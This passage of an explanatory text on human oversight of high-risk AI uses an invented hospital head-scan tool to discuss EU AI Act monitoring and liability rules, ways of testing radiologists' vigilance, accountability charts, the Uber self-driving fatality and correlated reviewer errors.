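Article 12 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A head-scan tool could apparently satisfy Article 12 without recording whether the radiologist agreed with it, although a hospital needs that information to monitor its overseers.

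Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The hospital in the earlier example needed seven and a half months of bleeds to detect a fall in sensitivity, so six months would be too short. The appropriate period may therefore be longer than the minimum, but data-protection law may limit how long a hospital can keep records that identify patients or staff.

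Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use", according to the European Commission's page on the article. The hospital's duty therefore depends heavily on what the manufacturer writes. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the expected accuracy and, where relevant, to explain how to collect and interpret the logs, which gives the hospital a starting point for a baseline. But neither article expressly requires the hospital to measure the tool's accuracy on its own patients. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

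Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider must describe how it will do this in a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Deployers may supply the data, but the article does not specify what hospitals must provide. A manufacturer that wants to know about missed bleeds will probably need a contract that requires hospitals to report them.

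The July 2026 amendment dropped the requirement for the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Commission must instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. Manufacturers of medical devices can add the required elements to the monitoring plans they already have under device law if the level of protection is equivalent.

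### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

Monitoring is of limited use if every correction needs a new regulatory review. Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. Once the plan is authorised, they can make the changes it describes without a new application.

The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the head-scan tool, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version catches at least 90% of bleeds in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one. Teaching the tool to detect tumours would change its intended use, so it would need a new application.

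The AI Act similarly treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 13 requires the instructions to list any changes planned in this way.

Advance authorisation can shorten the time between finding a fault and correcting it, but the regulator approves the tests before anyone knows what the fault will be. A test set without images from a hospital's scanner can't show whether the new version works on that scanner. The hospital therefore has to compare a pre-authorised update with the old version on its own scans.

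### Monitoring the overseers

To measure whether radiologists still catch the tool's mistakes, which its error rate does not show, a hospital can borrow a method from airport security. Software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The machine tells the screener it was a test if she reports it, or shows her what she missed if she lets the bag pass. The airport learns how many threats its screeners detect, and the screeners get practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see.

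Monitoring overseers matters because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

To test a radiologist, hospital software could add a stored scan to her queue with a wrong output from the AI tool, then remove the scan as soon as she signed her report, before anyone could act on the report. The tests would have to include some correct outputs as well as false alarms and misses, and each would need a believable patient history and images from a current scanner. If she could recognise the tests, the hospital would measure only how careful she was when she knew it was watching.

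Reliably measuring how often an overseer corrects the tool's wrong outputs takes time. If she corrects 14 of 20, her true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If she corrects 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. At one test every working day, 100 tests would take about five months.

Ordinary records can also help a hospital monitor its overseers. A sudden change in a radiologist's override rate is worth investigating, even though the rate alone cannot separate a good radiologist from a poor one. Suppose one radiologist's rate falls from 12% to 4% in the month after the hospital shortens its reading slots. The tool may have improved, the patients may have changed, or she may have stopped checking the tool's output. If she also starts to miss more test cases, the last explanation becomes much more likely. If the hospital records her reading before and after she sees the tool's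 output, it can also count how often the tool led her to correct a mistake and how often it led her to make one.

Review times can reveal only the most careless reviews. A radiologist who signs a report two seconds after opening a scan has not read the scan, but a ten-minute gap doesn't show that the radiologist spent that time examining it. If review times fall across a department, the cause may be management. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them.

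### The surveillance objection

A log might record how long each radiologist looked at each scan, when she disagreed with the tool and which tests she failed. A manager could use these records to discipline her or make her work faster. Staff who fear this may protect themselves in ways that harm oversight, such as leaving scans open to lengthen their recorded times, or agreeing with the tool because a mistake is easier to defend if the tool made it too.

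The law gives overseers some protection. In the EU, logs about identifiable employees are personal data, so the GDPR limits what an employer can do with them. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before the workers become subject to a high-risk system at work. A radiologist may not be "subject to" a tool she merely uses. But if her hospital used AI to evaluate her performance, that software could be a high-risk system under Annex III. The Act also lets member states and collective agreements protect workers further.

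A hospital could reduce the danger by showing individual results only to the radiologist and a clinical supervisor, giving managers figures for the whole team, and keeping test results out of decisions about pay. But overseers can differ greatly, as the bail judges did. If one radiologist corrects 90% of the tool's errors and a colleague corrects 30%, managers who see only the 60% average can't tell that some patients have much less protection than others. Someone who can offer training or assign a second reader has to see the individual figures.

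The objection therefore applies more to some uses of the data than to collecting it. A hospital that measures nothing about its overseers has no good evidence that they make patients safer. But if staff expect punishment and change their behaviour, the measurements become unreliable, so the hospital has a practical reason to agree with staff on limits to how the data will be used before it starts collecting it.

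### Automated monitors that apply human rules

Much of the monitoring cycle does not need a person. Software can calculate the PSI every night, count missing data and compare every ward with its baseline. People are bad at this kind of work; Gaube and colleagues cite research showing that attention lapses during long periods of passive watching.

Emre Kazim argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that people can no longer supervise systems that make millions of decisions, and that periodic reviews and sampled audits are not real oversight at that speed. He proposes that independent AI systems monitor them instead. People would set the rules and thresholds, the monitoring systems would alert people to serious risks, and every action would be logged and reversible. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance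 software, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

He is right about speed. If a fraud model starts blocking every customer's card, an automatic limit can stop it within seconds, while a weekly review would find the fault days later. AI agents strengthen his case because they act in many steps. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluations of these systems must cover models, tools and people together, which produces far more records than anyone could read.

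His dismissal of sampled audits is less convincing. An automated monitor can detect that the share of flagged scans has changed, but it usually can't determine whether a particular unflagged scan contains a bleed. A second AI model could read the scan, but it may miss the same bleeds if it learned from similar images. A radiologist who rereads a random sample can find bleeds that both models missed. Rereading is too slow to stop a sudden failure, but it provides the correct answers needed to test the automated monitor.

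People are also more likely than automated monitoring to notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. Measures of the tool's inputs, scores or errors would not show that emergency doctors had begun sending patients home because the tool hadn't flagged them. A nurse might notice this within a week and could report it if she knew whom to tell.

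## Distributed accountability: who answers for what

A nurse's warning that doctors are sending patients home too early achieves nothing unless somebody has a duty to act on it. Hospitals and lawmakers divide such duties among several people and organisations, and the word "responsible" then covers three different things:

- *Duty*: who has to do a task, such as testing a software update
- *Answerability*: who has to explain afterwards what happened, and to whom
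- *Liability*: who pays for the harm

The duty to do a task, the duty to explain a failure, liability for damages and punishment can fall on different people. Suppose an employed radiologist carelessly misses a bleed on a night when she has forty scans to read. Reading the scan was her duty. She may have to explain the miss to her professional body, while her department head has to explain why she had forty scans to read. The hospital or its insurer usually pays the patient. If she is suspended, she has to serve the suspension herself, even if an insurer pays the damages.

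*Taming artificial intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Someone is accountable if she must explain and justify her conduct to a forum that can question her, judge her and possibly impose consequences. The forum may be an employer, a regulator or a court. A safety officer whose monthly reports nobody reads has a duty, but she is hardly accountable in this sense.

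### A responsibility table for the head-scan tool

The table shows one reasonable way to divide accountability at the invented hospital, assuming it employs its radiologists. The hospital also owes them the training and support described earlier.

| Party | Controls | Must do | Must explain | May pay or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Design, instructions, updates | Test the tool on different scanners and patients; correct faults | To regulators and hospitals: what it tested and knew | Damages for a defective product; a fine or recall |
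| Hospital | Purchase, referral rule, staffing, fallback | Test the tool on its own patients; appoint overseers; suspend the tool if it becomes dangerous | To patients and regulators: why it used the tool and how it handled warnings | Damages for its own negligence and usually for its employees' |
| Department head | Rotas, reading time, second readers | Allow enough time; act on the problems radiologists report | To hospital management: staffing and unanswered reports | Her post |
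| Radiologist | Her reading and her report | Read the scans she receives; correct wrong outputs; report repeated errors | To patients and her professional body: why she accepted or overrode an output | Her licence, in a serious case |
| Regulator | Access to the market, inspections, recalls | Check the manufacturer's evidence; follow up incidents | To parliament, courts and public auditors | Rarely damages |

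A table arranged by party can still leave a task with no owner, or with two. Project managers therefore often use a RACI chart, which has a row for each task and records who does the work (responsible), who answers for it (accountable), whom to consult and whom to inform. The usual rule is one accountable person per row. For testing a software update, an engineer might do the work and the clinical safety officer answer for it, with the manufacturer consulted and the radiologists informed. The accountable entry should be a named person or post, because a department name such as "Radiology" doesn't show who must explain a missed test.

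### Duties that follow control

Grote and colleagues argue that people should answer only for what they can control, meaning that they understand what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. Control enables a person to prevent harm, and accountability gives her a motive to do so. Someone with only one of the two lacks either the means or the motive. Both problems arise when the person in control passes the blame to someone without control.

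Under this principle, responsibility for some errors is clear. With the referral rule described earlier, the tool clears 7,600 scans a year that no radiologist reads, and ten of them show bleeding. Since radiologists never receive these scans, whoever chose the 1% threshold is accountable for the missed bleeds and should be able to explain why ten a year were acceptable.

Grote and colleagues argue that accountability should move away from the user as a system becomes harder to predict. Users can answer for the results of a simple tool they understand. If only the developers can influence the system, they should answer for its results, and they might keep it predictable by stopping it from learning in use. If even the developers can't predict its behaviour, they can restrict it to conditions they have tested, such as well-lit photographs for a face-recognition system. If senior managers order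 a release that leaves the developers unable to control the system, the managers should answer for it.

Responsibility is harder to divide when harm has several causes. Suppose radiologists read every scan and normally catch 80% of the bleeds that the tool misses. The manufacturer then issues an update that raises the tool's misses from 50 to 70 a year. In the same month, the department head shortens reading slots, which cuts the radiologists' catch rate to 50%. The table shows how many bleeds both the tool and the radiologists miss each year.

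| | Old version: tool misses 50 | New version: tool misses 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reading slots: radiologists catch 80% | 10 | 14 |
| Short reading slots: radiologists catch 50% | 25 | 35 |

The two changes together add 25 missed bleeds. The update alone would have added four and the short slots alone 15, so the remaining six occur only because both changed. Splitting those six equally, as the Shapley value does, assigns seven missed bleeds to the manufacturer and 18 to the hospital, but an equal split is a convention that does not measure fault. The calculation also does not identify which patients belong to which share. Courts in many countries avoid this problem by letting the injured patient claim the full amount from any party that contributed and leaving the parties to divide it among themselves.

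The principle also needs a safeguard against people who give up control to avoid the duties attached to it. If a company answered only for behaviour it could predict, it could reduce its duties by selling a system it didn't understand. Duties should therefore depend on the control a party could reasonably have kept, as well as the control it has. Grote and colleagues do roughly this by holding developers accountable for opaque systems, which gives developers a reason to restrict those systems.

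Grote and colleagues propose that developers, users and their managers negotiate, throughout a system's life, who answers for what. A developer might accept the cost of making its system more transparent because users would then make fewer mistakes and bring fewer claims. Grote and colleagues have not tested this theory. It seems most likely to work between parties with similar bargaining power. A small hospital may have to accept a large vendor's standard contract. Patients take no part in the negotiation, so it protects them only if the others' interests happen to match theirs.

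Some harm begins outside any such arrangement. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) considers the patient who brings a chatbot's advice to an appointment. The doctor didn't choose the chatbot and may not know which version the patient used or what she told it. Xie and colleagues suggest checking how often reviewers of a complaint can recover the model, platform, time and data source. Without those details, nobody can establish whose advice caused the harm.

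### From importer to deployer, and Article 25

The AI Act defines two parties between the provider and the deployer, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text. An *importer* is based in the EU and places on the market a system that carries the name of someone established outside the EU. A *distributor* is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available. If an American company made the head-scan tool, a Dutch firm might import it and a German dealer might sell it to the hospital. The importer must check that the manufacturer has carried out the conformity assessment and prepared the technical documentation. The distributor checks mainly for the required marking and paperwork, and neither party has to find out whether the tool detects bleeds.

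The Act calls all these parties, including the hospital, "operators", but not the radiologist who uses the tool. Its chain of duties ends with her employer, and any duties she has come from her contract, her profession and national law.

Article 25 transfers duties from one party to another when someone changes the system. In the 2024 wording, a hospital that becomes a provider in any of the three ways listed in the first section takes over the provider's duties, and the original manufacturer stops being the provider of that particular system. The manufacturer must still cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. It can also protect its trade secrets.

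If the hospital retrained the head-scan tool to find tumours, it would change the tool's intended purpose. That is a substantial modification, so the hospital would have to arrange a new conformity assessment, write technical documentation and monitor the modified tool as a manufacturer would. Lowering the tool's cut-off is a less clear case, but it could also make the hospital a provider if the manufacturer hadn't planned for such adjustments in its original assessment and the new cut-off affected the tool's compliance with the accuracy requirements.

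This matches accountability to control reasonably well, since whoever changes the tool answers for the change. But the hospital also becomes answerable for parts it never touched and may not understand. That could discourage hospitals from tuning a tool locally, though a tool may need it, as Epic's sepsis model did. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by describing permitted adjustments in advance. Article 25 is in the deferred part of the Act, so it does not yet bind anyone.

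### WHO's human warranty and collective responsibility

The World Health Organization places more weight on who takes part in decisions. Its 2021 guidance, whose executive summary is reproduced in ICTworks' *WHO Guidance* (2021), proposes a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate a technology during development and use, at set points of human supervision before and after the algorithm produces an output. For the head-scan tool, one point might come before purchase, when radiologists and former patients discuss how many missed bleeds are tolerable. Another might be a quarterly review of actual misses. The warranty includes people whom a contract between vendor and hospital leaves out, but it doesn't determine who pays if they approve a tool that later harms someone.

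WHO's full guidance suggests *collective responsibility*, under which everyone involved in developing and deploying the technology is responsible for harm, whatever they intended and whether or not they could control the outcome. WHO intends this to stop each party from leaving a problem to the others. It conflicts with the principle that duties should follow control, but the conflict is smaller if collective responsibility governs only payment. A manufacturer and a hospital can both contribute to a patient's compensation without proof that either did wrong, and insurers can spread the cost. If collective responsibility also governed blame or discipline, a radiologist would be punished for a software fault she couldn't have detected.

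### Separate people to run, check and audit

The usual way to divide accountability within a single organisation is the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. One group runs the system and manages its everyday risks, a second advises and challenges the first, and internal auditors examine both and report to the board. The separation matters because a head of radiology who relies on an AI tool to keep up with demand has a reason to judge it leniently.

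The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a similar division. Measure 8.1 requires developers of large models that could cause widespread harm to allocate four risk responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses these responsibilities. The measure does not cover hospitals or makers of specialised tools like the one for head scans, so the hospital column is only an analogy.

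| Responsibility in the code | Main job | Rough hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervise how the organisation manages risk | Board or its quality committee |
| Risk ownership | Manage the risks of a particular model | Head of radiology |
| Risk support and monitoring | Help and check the risk owners | Clinical safety officer |
| Risk assurance | Judge independently whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal or outside auditor |

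Measure 8.2 requires developers to give the people in these roles suitable staff, money, information and computing power. This applies the control principle inside a company, because a risk owner who can't get computing time to test a model has little control. Measure 8.3 concerns the organisation's attitude to risk. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification.

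Separating the functions does not guarantee that any of them works. Many banks had three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the system had given them a misplaced sense of security. Staff in each line can relax because the others exist, and the second and third lines often depend on figures from the first.

### Responsibility that nobody feels

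Sharing responsibility can weaken it. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the fit ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it. Appointed overseers differ from bystanders because they have a job to do. But in a flight simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions.

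A written plan can make this more likely, as a worked hiring example from Gaube and colleagues shows. Software transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound and unfamiliar accents lead to transcription errors, which can lower a good applicant's score. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches the scores of different groups, and compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness. The technician and the compliance officers can each stop the software, but all the overseers decide for themselves when to act.

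Suppose scores fall by five points for applicants whose first language isn't English. The technician might wait for compliance to call the drop unfair, while compliance waits for the technician to report a fault. Each has the authority to stop the software and a plausible reason to leave it running. The organisation could instead require the technician to stop it after any such drop of five points or more, and let only compliance restart it. The example shows that a plan can leave it unclear who must act, but not how often real plans do.

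### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is shared, blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over what the system did absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

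One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in a situation they didn't understand. They made serious mistakes, but the airline and the manufacturer had also created a job in which pilots rarely flew by hand at high altitude until the automation failed.

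The best-known case involving AI happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its classification, which disrupted its prediction of her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the number of people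 in each test car from two to one.

The NTSB identified Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with the complacency that develops when automation usually works. It criticised Arizona's oversight of testing as well. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

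The case only partly fits Elish's concept. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so she had more control than the concept implies. But long, uneventful drives predictably wear down attention, and Uber chose to rely on one person's attention while removing other protections. Duty, answerability and liability also did not all fall on the same parties. Many parties had failed in their duties, and the NTSB obtained explanations from most of them. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez was convicted.

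### Nine reasons for putting a person in the loop

An organisation may want a person in the loop partly to have someone to blame. The law review article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that people fill in automated systems. The examples here apply those roles to the head-scan tool.

| Role | Purpose | Head-scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the system's results | Dismiss a false alarm |
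| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Read the queue after a crash |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explain the diagnosis |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Tell the patient in person |
| Accountability | Give others someone to hold liable or censure | Sign the report |
| Stand-in | Show that human values or concerns have been considered | Let the hospital advertise that a doctor is involved |
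| Friction | Slow the process down | Require approval before surgery |
| Warm body | Preserve human jobs | Keep a reading post |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Explain a score to ward staff |

One person can fill several of these roles and fail at others. A radiologist who signs every report without reading it fills the accountability role but not the corrective one. A law that requires only a person in the loop lets the organisation choose which role that person fills, and signing a report takes less effort than reading it carefully.

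Legislators often add a person to an automated system because people seem better at some tasks and machines at others. *Humans in the Loop* traces this approach to a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts for air traffic control, and calls it a trap. People can bend a rule when a case requires it, and machines don't tire, but combining the two creates new problems. For example, a tired person may accept whatever a consistent machine proposes. Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the combined system of person and machine. A regulator following this advice would first decide which roles the radiologist has to fill, then check whether she has the time, information and authority for each.

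### What clinicians expect to be blamed for

*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers, held between November 2025 and February 2026. One cardiologist said that if he rejected correct advice from an AI and the patient did badly, others would ask why he had ignored it. If the AI was wrong, he would still be responsible as the professional. A psychiatrist pointed out that Jordanian law doesn't settle whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company would be liable.

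An intensive-care nurse told the interviewer that she felt unable to challenge a doctor's order based on an AI's advice, and that nurses "carry risk but not authority". Dividing accountability between companies and hospitals would not address this problem. Several participants wanted developers, institutions and clinicians each to have defined responsibilities, with legal protection for clinicians who rely in good faith on a validated tool. Many added that without such rules they would protect themselves by keeping to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended.

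The study recorded expectations, and some participants had never used clinical AI, but an experiment in the United States suggests that the cardiologist's fears are realistic. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. This rose to 73% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had rejected its finding. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was 50%, but the difference from 56% could be due to chance. The radiologist was therefore more likely to be blamed after rejecting a correct AI finding, and had little or no protection when the AI had made the same mistake. Real jurors hear evidence and deliberate, so these percentages may not carry over to a courtroom.

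If radiologists expect this pattern, they have a personal reason to accept flags they doubt. Most of the head-scan tool's flags are false alarms, so radiologists who accepted flags to protect themselves would send many healthy patients for further treatment.

### Liability in the EU from December 2026

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier for a patient to claim against the manufacturer. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

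Proving a defect in an AI system can be difficult, so the directive gives the patient some help. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results and logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

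A mistake by someone else, such as the radiologist, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. This limits the moral crumple zone for compensation, but not for professional discipline or criminal charges. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The hospital that retrained its tool to find tumours could therefore take on a manufacturer's liability as well as a provider's duties.

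Many patients with missed bleeds would still receive no compensation. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A head-scan tool that misses one bleed in ten, the rate stated in its instructions, may meet that standard. If it does, and the hospital and the radiologist acted reasonably, nobody is liable.

Claims against hospitals, banks and employers that use AI depend mostly on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier by letting courts order disclosure and presume that a proven fault had influenced the AI's output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. One argument for dropping it was that the new product liability rules cover part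 of the same ground. But those rules apply only to death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, so an applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software would have to rely on equality law, data-protection law or national rules on fault.

Contracts can also affect who is held liable. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the legal scholar Charlotte Tschider argues that contractual limits on liability, along with weaknesses in negligence and product law, distance the organisations that create AI from the harm it causes. She proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, whose earlier choices shaped the product. Her proposal fits the control principle when the harm comes from design, but much less well when a hospital ignores clear instructions.

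### No-fault compensation

A no-fault fund would pay injured patients without requiring them to show that a product was defective or that someone was careless. WHO's 2021 guidance raises this possibility for medical AI. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) argues that AI strengthens the case for such schemes because patients may find it very hard to establish who was at fault. New Zealand has run a general no-fault accident scheme since 1974, and it covers injuries caused by medical treatment.

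The main objection to a compensation fund is that manufacturers and hospitals would have less reason to prevent harm. Nobody may investigate the cause, because patients can be paid without proving anything in court. A separate body can investigate instead, as New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner does for complaints about care.

The fund can preserve some of the incentive by basing each hospital's charges on its own record. Suppose one missed bleed in five causes serious harm that earlier treatment would have prevented, and the fund pays €200,000 for each such case. With the tool working alone, 50 misses a year lead to ten payments totalling €2 million, or €200 for each of the 10,000 scans. Under the referral rule, if radiologists catch every bleed referred to them, ten misses lead to two payments, or €40 a scan. A hospital that adopted the rule would save €1.6 million a year if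 its charges reflected its own record, but almost nothing if every hospital paid the same charge per scan.

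## How the components work in combination

A hospital that pays when it misses bleeds has a reason to avoid missing them, but it can do so only if the six components work together.

### One wrongly cleared scan

Suppose a 70-year-old man who takes blood thinners falls and hits his head. His scan shows a thin layer of blood beneath the skull, but the hospital's AI tool puts the probability of bleeding at 0.6%, marks nothing and rates the scan clear.

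Escalation brings the scan to a radiologist anyway. The hospital's usual threshold for a human reading is 1%, but for patients on blood thinners it is a third of that. The rule works only if the imaging software can access the man's prescriptions. If his family doctor had the only record of the drug, no radiologist would see the scan. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring gets worse when relevant cues are spread across several systems.

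The explanation on the radiologist's screen gives the tool's score, the reason for the referral and the manufacturer's warning that the tool is less reliable for thin bleeds. It can't show her where to look, because the tool found nothing. The outcome depends on her competency, since she has to search the whole scan and recognise a bleed that the tool rated very unlikely. She overrides the tool by writing the bleed into her report, and phones the emergency department before the man goes home.

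The hospital's log records the disagreement, along with the scanner and the software version. At the monthly review, the clinical safety officer finds that this was the fourth thin bleed the tool had missed on the same new scanner. The hospital has given the officer the duty and authority to suspend the tool on that scanner. The head of radiology must arrange for someone to reread the scans the tool has already cleared there, and the manufacturer must look for the fault.

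The table shows what happens if the hospital lacks one component and has the other five.

| Missing component | This patient | Later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | No radiologist sees the scan, and he goes home with a bleed | The log shows no disagreement, so the fault stays hidden for longer |
| Explanation | The radiologist doesn't know why the scan is in her queue and may read it less carefully | Radiologists keep trusting the tool on thin bleeds |
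| Competency | She accepts the clear reading | The log counts her agreement as evidence that the tool was right |
| Override | She sees the bleed but can't change the report until a supervisor approves it the next morning | The same delay affects every correction |
| Monitoring | He gets treatment | The tool keeps missing thin bleeds on that scanner |
| Distributed accountability | He gets treatment | The officer sees the pattern but can't suspend the tool, and nobody else has to |

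In this case, explanation is the easiest component to do without, because a good radiologist could find the bleed without the warning. A lack of competency is more damaging because it also misleads the people who monitor the tool. Giving an unskilled radiologist more power to override doesn't help, because she can easily add more errors than she removes.

Protecting this patient takes three steps, and all of them must succeed. Suppose the hospital refers 90% of such scans, its radiologists recognise 90% of the bleeds they receive, and they correct the report in time in 95% of those cases. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%. Perfecting any one step would raise that chance to 86% at most.

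### Two readers after the tool

Adding a second chain can help, because a bleed then goes unnoticed only if both chains fail. Suppose two radiologists each read all 8,600 scans that the tool leaves unflagged at its original cut-off, and either can report a bleed. These scans include the 50 bleeds that the tool missed.

| How the two radiologists read | Missed after the first | Missed after both |
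|---|---|---|
| Each misses 10%, independently | 5 | 0.5 |
| Each misses 10%, but only among the same ten difficult scans | 5 | 2.5 |
| The tool sways both, and each misses half | 25 | 12.5 |
| The tool sways the first, and the second repeats her conclusions | 25 | 25 |

The top two rows describe radiologists with the same average skill. In the second row, each finds all 40 of the easier bleeds and half of the ten difficult ones. Each difficult bleed therefore has a one in four chance of being missed by both, so together they miss an average of 2.5 bleeds instead of 0.5. A hospital that tested its radiologists separately would find that each misses 10% and could easily conclude that together they miss only 1%.

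If two readers have the same miss rate m, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m at 10% and no correlation, the share is 1%. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 1.9%, which nearly doubles the number of missed bleeds. In the example with ten difficult scans, the correlation is about 0.44.

Being swayed by the tool does more harm, because it also raises each reader's miss rate. Even the figure of 12.5 assumes the two readers' lapses are otherwise unrelated. At the rates in the English eye-tracking study described earlier (71% of AI-missed cancers found unaided, 39% with the AI), two independent readers would miss about four of the 50 bleeds without the AI and about 19 with it. Head scans may differ from mammograms, so these numbers are rough.

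The extra readings also add work and false alarms. Two radiologists would do 17,200 readings a year. If each independently raised a false alarm on 2% of the clear scans, they would together flag about 340 healthy patients.

### Why layers fail together

Readers can miss the same things partly because they use the same data. If the patient moved during the scan, the blur can hide a bleed from the tool and both radiologists. A doctor who has examined the patient can add more than another reader, because the doctor may have noticed slurred speech, which the scan cannot show. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had a similar advantage over their software because they had heard the calls.

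When a screen shows earlier findings, readers' judgments become dependent on one another, even if they could have judged separately. A second radiologist who opens a scan and sees that the tool found nothing and a colleague reported it as normal has to contradict both to report an abnormality. If the colleague is her head of department, deference makes this harder.

Time pressure can weaken every layer at once, because a night with too many scans is busy for both readers. Adding another hurried reader is therefore a poor remedy. The public-policy scholar Ben Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's summary of his comments, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

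The layers that work over weeks also depend on front-line staff. A safety officer who learns about errors only from radiologists' overrides will see fewer of them as the radiologists defer more to the AI. The blind rereadings described earlier would keep this layer independent of overrides.

The most direct way to reduce dependence on an AI is to have people judge a case before they see its answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar measures with 199 people who used an AI to help them choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so hospital staff might resist them.

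Reading the scan before seeing the tool's result is also of limited use if the radiologist can change her reading afterwards without anyone knowing. Suppose she records a possible bleed, sees that the tool rates the scan clear and deletes her finding. The hospital could make the software keep her first reading and send every such disagreement to a second radiologist, who would give her own opinion before seeing either of the others. This would take extra time, but only on scans where the first radiologist had suspected a bleed.

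### Two people for a biometric match

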